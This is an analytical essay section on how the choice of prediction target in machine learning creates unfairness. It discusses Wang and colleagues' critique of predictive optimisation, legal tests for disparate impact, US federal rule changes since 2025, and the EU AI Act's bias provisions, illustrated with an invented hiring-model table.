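Wang and colleagues argue that a mismatch between target and goal is built into *predictive optimisation*, their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and then making decisions about them based on the predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They studied eight in detail and found at least partial evidence for each of seven objections in every case.

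One objection is that developers can rarely observe what they care about, so they must predict something else. Wang and colleagues add that developers may not share society's goals. For example, the police may want to issue more speeding tickets, while the public wants safer roads. Some goals are too vague to define, and others, such as those of college admissions, have too many parts for one variable to capture. Social scientists also rely on proxies, but mostly to study groups, whereas predictive systems use them to make decisions about individuals.

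Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate. They want developers to justify a system before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove that it causes harm.

One reply is that better labels have already reduced measured bias, as in the manufacturer's experiment with a label that combined health and cost. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats the target as one of several design decisions that developers can examine, and describes a test of whether a proposed target predicts related outcomes. For example, a hospital could check whether patients with high values of the label later make more emergency visits. It would have to compare patients from different groups with the same label value, because cost would probably pass a test that pooled all patients.

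The reply shows that an imperfect label need not be very unfair. Some mismatch will always remain, but developers can sometimes make it much more even between groups. Caseworkers and fixed rules also rely on incomplete signs of need. But the reply does not help when aims conflict, because a company that wants to predict cost has no reason to adopt a better measure of health. Nor does it weaken the argument about the burden of proof, since developers know what their model predicts and usually hold the data needed to test it, while the people it scores have neither advantage.

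### What the source of a gap changes in law

US law distinguishes between *disparate treatment*, intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and *disparate impact*, using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause covers only disparate treatment, while some civil rights statutes cover both. For a neutral-looking rule, the constitutional question is whether someone chose it because of its effect on a group or despite that effect.

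By this standard, choosing cost as the label for convenience or profit is not disparate treatment, because the developer chose it in spite of any harm to Black patients. Proving disparate treatment would require evidence that someone wanted that harm. Passi and Barocas note that an employer could deliberately pick a target that stands in for race or gender, and that this would be hard to prove because the target would look neutral. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want companies to keep their training data and a record of the objective for use in lawsuits. A court could then ask whether it was reasonable to predict that outcome, which is much harder to ask about a manager who hires by instinct.

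A disparate impact case does not require proof of intent. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe three steps in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* First, the person suing shows that a practice produces a gap between groups. The organisation can then argue that the practice is necessary for a legitimate business goal. Finally, the person suing can point to a *less discriminatory alternative* that would serve the goal equally well.

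The source of the gap matters most in the last two steps. If a model predicts its label badly for one group, a more accurate model may be the alternative. If the gap reflects a real difference in the outcome, the organisation has a stronger defence. If the gap comes from the choice of label, the defence depends largely on the organisation's aim. A company that wanted to predict cost can say that the score did so, while one that wanted to find sick patients cannot easily defend predicting cost as necessary. The company that chose the wrong label through carelessness may therefore have the weaker defence, even though the company that wanted to predict cost cared less about patients' health.

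### Alternatives that predict different things

Laufer and colleagues compare models that share a target, using their accuracy and the gap in selection rates. Developers can often build many equally accurate models that select different people, so a less discriminatory one may well exist. But good results on existing data don't prove that it does. Someone could write a rule that stores the correct answer for everyone in the company's old records and accepts all its recent applicants. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no gap among the recent applicants, but it would be useless. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on new people.

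They set aside disputes about the target but note that a plaintiff could challenge the target too. In that case, accuracy is a poor basis for comparing models, because each model will usually be best at predicting its own label. Passi and Barocas suggest the better test of whether another target would serve the business objective at least as well and reduce the disparity.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this target disadvantages them even if they do the job better. Suppose such a company has 100 customer service jobs, 100 applicants with an immigrant background and 400 without. The figures below are invented.

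| | Model trained on punctuality | Model trained on customers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Hires who are rarely late | 90% | 80% |
| Customers helped per hire each day | 50 | 52 |
| Selection rate, immigrant background | 12% | 16% |
| Selection rate, other applicants | 22% | 21% |

If the company's goal is to help customers, the second model serves it better and halves the gap, so it is a less discriminatory alternative. If the goal is punctuality, the second model serves it worse and does not qualify. If sued, the company therefore has an incentive to say that its goal was whatever its model predicted. A court would need independent evidence of its goal, such as how the company treats its current staff. If it has never disciplined anyone for being late, punctuality was probably not essential.

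In the health case, the model trained on avoidable costs might be a stronger alternative than the one trained on chronic conditions, because it would also suit an insurer interested only in savings.

### US federal rules since 2025

Since 2025, US federal agencies have been withdrawing rules against disparate impact. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including those of most hospitals. In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations to carry out Executive Order 14281. One of these provisions had banned "criteria or methods of administration" with discriminatory effects. It could plausibly have covered the choice of target, because the target is the criterion by which a system ranks people.

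The Transportation Department followed with a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that took effect on 11 June, and the Department of Education (2026) did the same in July. The federal health department, HHS, announced a rule on 23 July. LeadingAge reports that HHS issued it without inviting public comment and it took effect immediately.

HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance their numbers by race. The concern about balancing applies less to a change of label, because a hospital can rank patients by illness instead of cost without using anyone's race. The department will still consider statistical disparities, alongside other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. An audit could support a case, but a gap caused by a cost label would be weak evidence of intent, since carelessness or the pursuit of profit could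 explain it.

Employment is different because in 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal employment regulator has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines for review. Withdrawing them would not repeal the statute, so workers could still sue over an employer's choice of target. States can also apply their own laws, as New York's regulators did in 2019 when they told UnitedHealth that the score's results were unlawful even if unintended.

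Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes, and a 2024 rule applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patients' care. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the rule that concerned gender identity. HHS explains in the Federal Register (2026) that it cannot enforce those parts, but the rest of the rule remains in force.

The general ban is broad enough to cover a badly chosen target, but the duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs. Health organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables measuring characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital would have had to examine the commercial score because it used age and sex, but could not have found the problem with its label from the list of inputs. A hospital's search could miss a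 cost model that used none of these characteristics. HHS's new position on Title VI also makes the department less likely to treat an unintended disparity as discrimination under this rule.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and public services. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for these uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

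Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health or safety, affect their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce such biases. These duties mainly concern data, but the article also covers developers' assumptions about what their data measure, such as the assumption that cost represents need. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise for. The Act therefore makes developers record the objective and examine some of the reasoning behind it, but it does not tell them which objective to choose.

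The 2026 amendment also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The permission, which previously covered only developers of high-risk systems, now also covers organisations that use those systems and developers and users of other AI, but it does not require them to look for bias. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they may not share it with other parties. A hospital could use this data to compare costs and illness by ethnicity, but it would still need a measure of illness.

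EU equality law is a more direct way to challenge a target. It bans indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court can therefore question both the target and the aim behind it. But Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most anti-discrimination laws cover only certain characteristics, such as skin colour. If a score underestimated the needs of poor patients, they might have no claim under these laws unless it also disadvantaged a protected group.
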